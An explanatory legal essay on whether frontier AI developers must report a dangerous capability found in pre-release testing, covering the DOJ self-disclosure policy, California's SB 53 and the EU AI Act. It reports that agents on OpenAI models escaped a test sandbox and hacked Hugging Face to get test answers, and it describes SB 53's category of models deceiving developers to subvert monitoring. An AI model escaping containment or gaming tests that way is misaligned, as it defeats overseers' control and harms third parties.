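# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities when no law has been broken

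## What self-disclosure programmes reward, and why a dangerous capability falls outside them

A corporate self-disclosure programme is a public authority's standing offer to treat a company more leniently if it reports its own breach of the law before the authority finds it. Prosecutors, competition authorities and regulators make such offers because companies hold most of the evidence of their own wrongdoing. American authorities have particular reason to do so, since US law typically imposes no formal duty to tell enforcement authorities about potential wrongdoing (Warin, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Reporting to the Authorities and Other Disclosure Obligations*).

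Frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive general-purpose AI models, hold private evidence of a different kind. Before release, they and their outside testers check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. If it could, they have made a capability discovery, meaning a finding that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. Public safety officials and other developers about to train a similar model would want to know about it. People disagree about how to get the finding to them. Some want a legal duty to report, others want legal protection for companies that do, and others would rely on voluntary channels. The disagreement arises because existing programmes reward a company for admitting misconduct, and a developer with a dangerous model usually hasn't committed any.

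### A finding with no wrongdoer

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it. Its biosecurity team recruits volunteers who have some laboratory training but no experience with pathogens, and asks them to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Some can use the model, while the rest have only a search engine. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The volunteers with the model score about as well as experts, and far better than the other group. The difference between the groups measures uplift, which is how much using a model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task.

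The exercise stays on paper. Nobody has ordered DNA or grown anything, nobody outside the company has used the model, and the company has followed every rule that applies to it. The developer has a serious warning about something that has not happened, and the warning's accuracy is unknown because a plan that impresses graders may still fail in the laboratory. For an American company considering what it would gain by telling the government, the broadest existing offer of leniency is the Justice Department's.

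### What the Justice Department offers

The Department of Justice released its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy on 10 March 2026. The Department's Criminal Division traces its own version to 2016 and had last revised it in May 2025. The new policy covers corporate crime across the Department, except antitrust, and replaces the separate policies of divisions and US Attorney's Offices. It was still in force on 1 October, when the head of the National Fraud Enforcement Division told prosecutors there to follow it, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*.

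The best outcome on offer is a declination, a prosecutor's decision not to charge a company that could have faced charges. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary that officials updated in July 2026, lists four conditions:

1. The company voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to an appropriate criminal component of the Department.
2. It fully cooperated with the Department's investigation.
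3. It remedied the misconduct in a timely and appropriate way.
4. There were no aggravating circumstances.

A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it meets the five tests set out in Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The company must disclose the misconduct in good faith to the right part of the Department. The Department must not already know of the misconduct, and the company must have had no prior obligation to disclose it to the Department. The company must also come forward before exposure or a government investigation is imminent, and reasonably promptly after it learns what happened. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that when an employee has complained both internally and to the Department, the company can still qualify if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later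 than 120 days after receiving the internal complaint.

The remaining conditions are also demanding. Cooperation includes giving the Department of Justice the relevant facts about every individual involved in the misconduct. For remediation, the Department kept the standards of its May 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, under which a company analyses the root causes of the misconduct and disciplines the employees responsible. Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, its spread within the company, the severity of the harm and a record of similar offences. Prosecutors may still decline to charge despite such circumstances, after weighing them against the company's conduct since the offence.

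A company that gets a declination pays no federal criminal fine, but Baker Botts' *One Policy For All* points out that it must still give up its gains and compensate victims, and that the Justice Department makes the declination public. Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering group, received a declination in June 2026 after two of its subsidiaries exported over $70 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without the required US licences. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* credits Bosch with prompt disclosure, full cooperation and proper remediation. Bosch gave up $11,430,098 in profits, part of which counted towards a $36,184,680 fine from the Commerce Department.

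If a company reports in good faith but its report falls short of the definition of voluntary self-disclosure, the Department calls the case a "near miss". Prosecutors will normally sign a non-prosecution agreement with such a company if it has cooperated and remedied the misconduct. Under the agreement, they hold back charges while the company keeps certain promises. Companies with aggravating circumstances serious enough to warrant a criminal resolution can receive the same terms on the same conditions. The agreement lasts fewer than three years, requires no independent compliance monitor, and sets a fine between 50% and 75% below the low end of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines. The 2025 version of the policy fixed the reduction at 75%, so accounts that give only that figure are out of date.

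The first near-miss agreement, which the Department announced on 27 October 2026, shows how a report can fall short. Extreme Networks, a networking company, had filled 11 orders for a Russian weapons manufacturer through its Russian subsidiary, where some employees had concealed who the buyer was. Bracewell's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* recounts that a whistleblower raised part of the matter inside the company in April 2022, and that the company investigated but went to the Department only in October, after a journalist had asked for comment and days before the article came out. Prosecutors held that this was too late to count as voluntary, but gave the company significant credit for its earlier efforts. It agreed to pay $975,721.84, half as a fine and half as forfeiture. The agreement runs for three years but allows early termination. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ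 National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) observes that this term departs from the policy's "fewer than three".

For everyone else, prosecutors have discretion over the form and length of the resolution, the compliance obligations and the penalty. A company that did not report but cooperated once investigators arrived may get up to 50% off its fine.

Criminal antitrust cases follow separate rules. The Department of Justice's department-wide policy does not cover the Antitrust Division when it enforces sections 1 to 38 of Title 15 of the US Code, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). That division runs an older scheme, which the department's *Leniency Policy* describes as tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. Both companies and individuals that took part in a cartel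 can apply, but they must still have a crime to report. Even the regulatory schemes that cut penalties for problems a company finds in its own audits require a breach.

### Where the virus finding drops out

The developer with the virus result cannot meet the first condition because it has no misconduct to disclose, and a prosecutor has no charge to decline. The other conditions do not fit either. Cooperation would require the company to name the individuals responsible, and remediation would require it to discipline them, but these are testers who did their jobs well. The company also has no profits to hand back, because the model is unreleased.

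The developer falls outside these programmes because it has committed no offence. Bosch and Extreme Networks had something to settle with the National Security Division because they had broken export-control law. The subject matter would not exclude the developer, since the division's officials would presumably take an interest in biological weapons.

Reports made only to regulators generally earn no credit under the policy, but prosecutors may accept good-faith ones where the circumstances make that appropriate. The National Law Review describes a potential benefit for companies that tell a regulator about a problem before they perceive any criminal liability. A developer that had told a federal agency about its model, and later turned out to have committed a crime in connection with it, could argue that it had come forward early. That argument looks weak, because prosecutors would decide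 case by case and a description of what a model can do does not disclose what the company did wrong.

Even a successful argument would give a developer only limited protection, because a declination covers federal criminal charges and little else. Bosch owed the Commerce Department more than three times what it gave up to the prosecutors. Extreme Networks agreed to a $1,529,685 penalty with the Treasury in addition to its non-prosecution agreement, though part of the criminal payment counted towards that penalty. Neither resolution protects individual employees from prosecution. The policy would not help a developer that mainly fears a lawsuit from victims or a case from a state attorney general, even if the Justice Department extended it to cover dangerous capabilities.

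### Why knowing about a danger is normally no crime

A serious crime normally requires both an act that the law forbids (the *actus reus*, or guilty act) and the state of mind that the offence specifies (the *mens rea*, or guilty mind). Depending on the offence, that state of mind may be an intention to bring about a result, knowledge of certain facts, or recklessness about a risk. A failure to act can count as the guilty act only where the law already imposed a duty to act.

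The US federal ban on biological weapons makes it a crime knowingly to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or knowingly to assist a foreign state or an organisation in doing so. The developer of an AI model does not want a weapon, and it has no agent or toxin, because a model that can explain how to culture a virus is not itself a virus, however good the explanation.

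Another federal statute comes closer because it covers information. It forbids people to teach the making of a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, if they intend that someone use it for a violent federal crime. It also forbids them to teach a particular person whom they know to have such a plan. A developer that has run an internal test has given the information to volunteers who have no such plan. It may suspect that some future customer will be malicious, but that isn't the same as knowing what a particular person intends. The rules on accomplices have much the same result. Under federal law, a helper is liable only if they take some step towards the crime, they intend to bring it about, and somebody commits it.

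The developer's knowledge is therefore not a guilty act, and without some criminal purpose it rarely amounts to a guilty mind either. But if the team had tested the model's instructions by growing a controlled pathogen without the necessary registration, that experiment could be a crime. The developer could then disclose the experiment under the March 2026 policy and seek a declination for it. Releasing the model also changes the developer's position, because a release is an act. Many states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that puts people at risk of injury even if nobody is hurt. It is doubtful how well that offence fits the release of software, but a developer that released the model despite its own test results would face more legal risk than one that withheld it.

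### What the knowledge can do later

Even if a developer breaks no law by knowing about a dangerous capability, that knowledge can be used against it in court if someone is later harmed. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show, among other things, that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is often difficult to prove with a new technology, but it is much easier to prove with an internal document in which the developer's own specialists foresaw the harm.

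Recklessness depends on knowledge even more directly. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that never measured the risk can at least argue that it was unaware of it, but a company with the test report on file has to argue that it responded sensibly. In many states, a jury that finds conscious disregard can also award punitive damages on top of compensation.

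A developer can't reliably avoid this problem by not testing. Under negligence law, a company can also be liable for failing to find out what a reasonable company would have found out, so a developer that avoided a test all its competitors run could lose on that ground instead.

A developer's public statements can also put it at legal risk. Suppose the developer states in a published safety summary that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. If it already had the virus result, that assurance is misleading. The Federal Trade Commission Act bars deceptive business practices, and the Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If executives repeat the assurance to investors or federal officials knowing it is false, they may commit fraud or the crime of making false statements. The company would then have misconduct to disclose, but the misconduct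 would be the false assurance. The capability would matter only as proof that the assurance was false. A vague safety summary carries less of this risk than a specific one, and saying nothing usually carries even less, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise either.

### The incentive problem

Even companies that have broken the law weigh whether disclosure is worthwhile. Steptoe's *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision* argues that the Justice Department emphasises leniency and largely leaves out the cost of disclosure and the likelihood that the government would have discovered the conduct anyway. Internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars. The chance of detection ranges from near certainty in cases about false claims on government money to a historically much lower figure in foreign bribery.

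A simple inequality captures the trade. Let *p* be the chance that the government finds the misconduct unaided, *F* the penalty if it does, *f* the penalty after a voluntary report, and *C* the other costs of reporting. On legal terms alone, disclosure pays when

*pF > f + C*.

The March 2026 policy lowers *f*. For a capability discovery, both *F* and *f* are already zero because there is no offence to penalise. The left side is then zero whatever the value of *p*, so any cost favours silence. Leniency cannot change that because there is no penalty to reduce.

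Reporting a dangerous capability carries risks for the developer. Officials may leak the report or ask questions that delay the model's release. The report also gives any future claimant a dated document showing that senior people in the company took the danger seriously enough to tell the government. This last risk is easy to overstate, because the internal test report exists whether or not anyone sends it to the federal government, and a claimant's lawyers can usually obtain it through the ordinary exchange of documents before trial. Reporting can also help the defence, as evidence that the company behaved responsibly, particularly if it then held back the release or strengthened its safeguards. A developer that reported the danger and then released the model unchanged is probably in the worst position.

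The inequality also leaves out reputation, conscience and the wish to be on good terms with regulators, any of which may matter more to a particular developer than *C*. It covers only legal incentives. For the virus finding, a self-disclosure programme gives the developer no reason to report, while general liability law gives it at least some reason to keep quiet.

### Capability, near miss, incident and violation

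Much of the argument about reporting is confused because people use one word for several different situations. The table shows the same virus-planning model in four of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Has the developer broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Something a model can do | In a pre-release test, volunteers using the model plan at expert level | Normally not |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm and did not | After release, a user follows the plan until a DNA supplier refuses the order | Not necessarily, though the user probably has |
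| Incident | A harmful or dangerous event that has taken place; each reporting law has its own definition | The user obtains the DNA elsewhere and people fall ill | Depends on what the developer knew and did |
| Violation | A breach of a legal rule, with or without harm | The developer tells investors that the model failed the test | Yes |

The categories overlap, but a case can fall into one without falling into another. The violation in the Bosch case was exporting without a licence, and the Justice Department's account mentions no injury to anyone. People could also fall ill because of a model whose developer had complied with every statute. If an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers during a test, that is already an incident, but it is harder to say whether its developer has committed a computer crime, because the offence depends on somebody's state of mind.

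Prosecutors and safety engineers mean nearly opposite things by "near miss". Engineers use it for an event in which the harm did not happen. In the Justice Department's policy, it means that the misconduct did happen and the company narrowly failed to qualify for a declination. McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* gives the typical reasons: the Department already knew, the company had a prior duty to disclose, or it waited too long. Extreme Networks was a near miss in this sense after four years of unlawful sales to a weapons manufacturer. An AI developer would be misreading the phrase if it took it as an offer to companies that catch a danger in time.

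The choice of word also determines which findings a reporting law covers. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both contain duties to report incidents, and a company that ignores such a duty breaks the law. The virus finding would not normally trigger such a duty, because it is an internal test result and no incident has occurred.

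## What the laws in force require when nobody has yet been harmed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American state law to require frontier developers to report incidents. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts further duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a reportable event.

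### The four critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The Act gives that name to four kinds of event:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
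2. Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;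 or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The developer whose volunteers produced expert-level plans for making a virus may well have found a catastrophic risk in this sense. The Act makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Volunteers with only a search engine did far worse, which counts against the exception, though perhaps not decisively, since the facts could be public but hard to assemble. Even so, the developer doesn't have to report a catastrophic risk until it has materialised and caused harm. The deception category doesn't cover the finding either, because the model did what the testers asked and deceived nobody.

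The Act's opening findings suggest a wider purpose for incident reporting, describing it as a way for government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. Together, these provisions give a lawyer only a weak argument that the virus result is reportable, because the definition is a closed list and courts more readily use findings to interpret doubtful words in a list than to add an item to it. Another finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, which fits the list better.

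In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the incident with each element of the deception category and thought it unclear whether OpenAI had any duty to report. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything. The test was meant to elicit hacking skill in a controlled setting, so it probably wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

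Cal OES was less hesitant. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His testimony does not bind a court, but Cal OES receives the reports, so developers deciding whether to file one will probably take his reading seriously.

Arnold and Llerena object that the deception category makes a developer settle contested questions before it reports, when the report is supposed to help settle them. A developer in doubt can still report, but the Act encourages voluntary reports only when a critical safety incident involves a model too small to count as a frontier model. It does not encourage them for a dangerous test result in a model that is large enough.

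### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to what is already a critical safety incident, so it does not cover a developer that believes its virus-planning model is about to cause a death but has seen no harm and no deception.

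The report needs only the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential online portal. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act, so Californians cannot use that law to obtain them. The Attorney General or Cal OES may still forward a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

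AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the Act in full, contains no immunity clause. No provision bars the Attorney General from using a report against the developer that filed it, and the closing provisions preserve all rights and remedies under existing law. The public-records exemption stops a journalist from getting the report on request, but it does not by itself stop an injured person from seeking the report, or the facts in it, through a lawsuit.

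The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

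Under SB 53, the penalty for staying silent (*F* in the earlier inequality) is greater than zero when a large developer has a critical safety incident, but zero when it only discovers a dangerous capability.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and Governor, with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the agency keeps to the reading it gave in August, the first report will leave out the Hugging Face attack. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its remit covers who has to report, but not which incidents they have to report.

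### The public transparency report

SB 53 offers two other ways the virus finding might be disclosed. One is the transparency report that a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its own safety framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If the virus test was one of those assessments, the summary should reflect it.

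However, a developer has to publish a transparency report only if it releases the model. If it is alarmed by the result and shelves the model, it never has to publish one. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is development or evaluation. When the developer releases the model, health officials and rival companies may learn of the danger on the same day as the customers who could exploit it.

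The published account may also lack detail. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a description of how a model helps people make a virus is an obvious candidate for redaction. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has the virus result therefore risks violating the Act if it publishes a claim that its model gives no help with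 biological weapons.

The safety framework could in principle produce an earlier warning. A large developer must publish one that describes the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous and what it does when a model reaches them. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the commitments in a framework are legally binding, with the same maximum penalty of $1 million for each breach. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government whenever a model crossed its biological-weapons threshold would therefore have a legal duty to report that capability. SB 53 doesn't require developers to make this promise, and a developer that makes it can remove it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

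### The confidential summaries of internal use

The other route applies even before a model is released. Developers use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs Cal OES in writing.

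The virus finding may not belong in such a summary, because the test measured what an outsider could do with the model and the summary concerns risks from the developer's own use of it. A careful developer might include the result because an employee could misuse the model, but another could reasonably leave it out. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither SB 53 nor the European code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment. The paper's list of what to include has a question about how far an internal model's capabilities exceed those of the public versions, with a sudden jump in offensive hacking ability as an example. If developers answered questions like that in their summaries, Cal OES would learn of many capability discoveries.

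The duty also covers only assessments a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum, a company has a reason to make the assessment less rigorous or skip it. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use and to follow that framework, but the developer still writes it.

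Even a finding that reaches Cal OES may not be passed on. The Act requires the agency to restrict access to these reports to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows Cal OES to forward incident and employee reports to other authorities, but that clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The annual public report covers only incidents. Cal OES might therefore hold the only official account of a biological-weapons capability without clear authority to send it to the federal specialists who could assess it. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because internal-use reports are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

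SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

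In response to the summer's hacks, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies on 18 September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had already proposed an amendment in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

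The recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that by 26 November Newsom had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators were not due back until 7 December, so SB 53 was still unamended at that point. Adding loss-of-control incidents would cover cases like Hugging Face but not the virus finding, in which nobody lost control of the model.

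### What counts as a serious incident in the European Union

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also attaches its reporting duties to incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
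- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single serious injury can be enough, so the threshold is much lower than California's 50 people. But the event must have led to one of the outcomes, and an internal test that shows what a model could do has not led to any of them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the main provision for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, keep their models secure, and track, document and report relevant information about serious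 incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Article 55 therefore does more than SB 53 to make the company look for the danger. A developer with the virus result would have to assess and reduce the risk it revealed. But the duty to notify the AI Office immediately covers only serious incidents.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a medical device, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty applies to developers of general-purpose models only if they also provide a high-risk system. It has little practical force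 for now. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Commission's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI fills in the detail of Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

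| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send a further report at least every four weeks, then a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events and analyse its root causes, which is far more than the short statement California requires.

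The five-day category applies even when nobody has been injured, so it can cover events that SB 53 does not. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but that alone does not establish that it was required to. GovAI criticizes the EU system for not requiring an independent outside investigation of what went wrong.

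### Whether the model report reaches the AI Office before release

The part of the Code most likely to cover the virus finding is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory must write before it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report describes the model, explains how the company identified and analysed the systemic risks, gives the results of its evaluations, and justifies the decision to go ahead. Every signatory must assess the risks from chemical and biological weapons, so a developer that had run the virus test on a model it was about to sell in the EU would have to include the result.

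The AI Office may still not see the report before the model is released. The Code requires a signatory to give the Office access by the time it places the model on the market. That can be the day of release, and there is no waiting period in which officials could read the report and object. The signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the company's reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the overall risk landscape, but it need not include the complete evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore receive the details of the virus test about three weeks after customers received the model.

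If the developer withholds the model from the EU market, no model report is due. Europe's system shares a weakness with California's transparency report, because a developer that takes a finding seriously enough to hold a model back can lawfully go without telling anyone for as long as it does so. Using the model internally may not trigger a report either. Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a provider's own use of a model as placing it on the market in some cases, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

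It is also somewhat unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 refers to systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines a provider's obligations apply throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer planning a European launch would be unwise to rely on the exclusion, though one with no such plan has a stronger case that it applies.

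The AI Office does get one early signal. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Since the criterion is usually the amount of computing power used in training, the notice can arrive before training ends. The Office learns from the notice that a powerful model exists or soon will, but not what testers later find.

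### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can also require a provider to hand over documents and information, including the technical documentation, which must contain the results of the model's evaluation. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an inquiry by sending the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a concrete and identifiable risk.

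If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the provider to mitigate the risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

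These fines can be far larger than California's, and a developer that concealed the virus result when asked directly would run a serious risk. But the Commission has to ask the right company at the right time, and it may have no particular reason to do so without an incident or a model report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as largely similar to SB 53, apart from a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement for more detailed safety frameworks. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

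The New York legislature originally passed a broader duty. The 2025 version of RAISE covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Later amendments replaced this definition with California's. The earlier text would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it still required an event, and the virus result would have been hard to count as one.

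Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two states, according to Arnold and Llerena. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* identifies SB 315 as the first law to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor might well learn of the virus result, but the company's duty to report it to the state would still depend on whether it fell into one of California's four categories.

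### General American rules

No federal statute requires AI developers to report a dangerous capability before it causes harm, although members of Congress have introduced bills that would. The closest thing to a federal instruction came in October 2026, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The task force's announcement could not by itself create a legal duty, and it concerned incidents, not capabilities.

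Securities and Exchange Commission rules require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. A break-in at the company's own systems could qualify, but a test showing that its model can plan a virus is not a cybersecurity incident. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and would come under the rule once its shares trade publicly.

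Securities law does not require companies to reveal everything investors might want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission can support a claim under the main rule against misleading statements to investors only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The rule can therefore apply to a false assurance about the model, as can the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices, but neither is likely to reach a developer that has said nothing on the subject. All 50 states have data-breach laws, but these cover exposed personal information and do not require developers to report dangerous capabilities.

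A Reuters explainer that Channel NewsAsia carried on 16 September 2026 reached the same conclusion about American law as a whole. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. The explainer has no legal authority, but the statutes support its conclusion. That conclusion covers only public disclosure, so it is compatible with the duty to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, which is the only standing American duty under which the virus finding might reach a government before release.

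### Who must tell whom

| Who must report | To whom | What | When | Is the virus finding covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, under SB 53 | Cal OES | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | No |
| The same developers, in an emergency | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours | No |
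| Large frontier developers, under SB 53 | The public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Before or at deployment | Yes, if the developer tested under its framework and releases the model; redaction possible |
| Large frontier developers, under SB 53 | Cal OES, in confidence | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Doubtful |
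| Frontier developers, under New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55 of the EU AI Act | AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No |
| Signatories of the EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Model report, including evaluation results | By the time of release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes, if they release the model in the EU |
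| Providers of high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the EU AI Act | National market surveillance authority | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days; high-risk obligations postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
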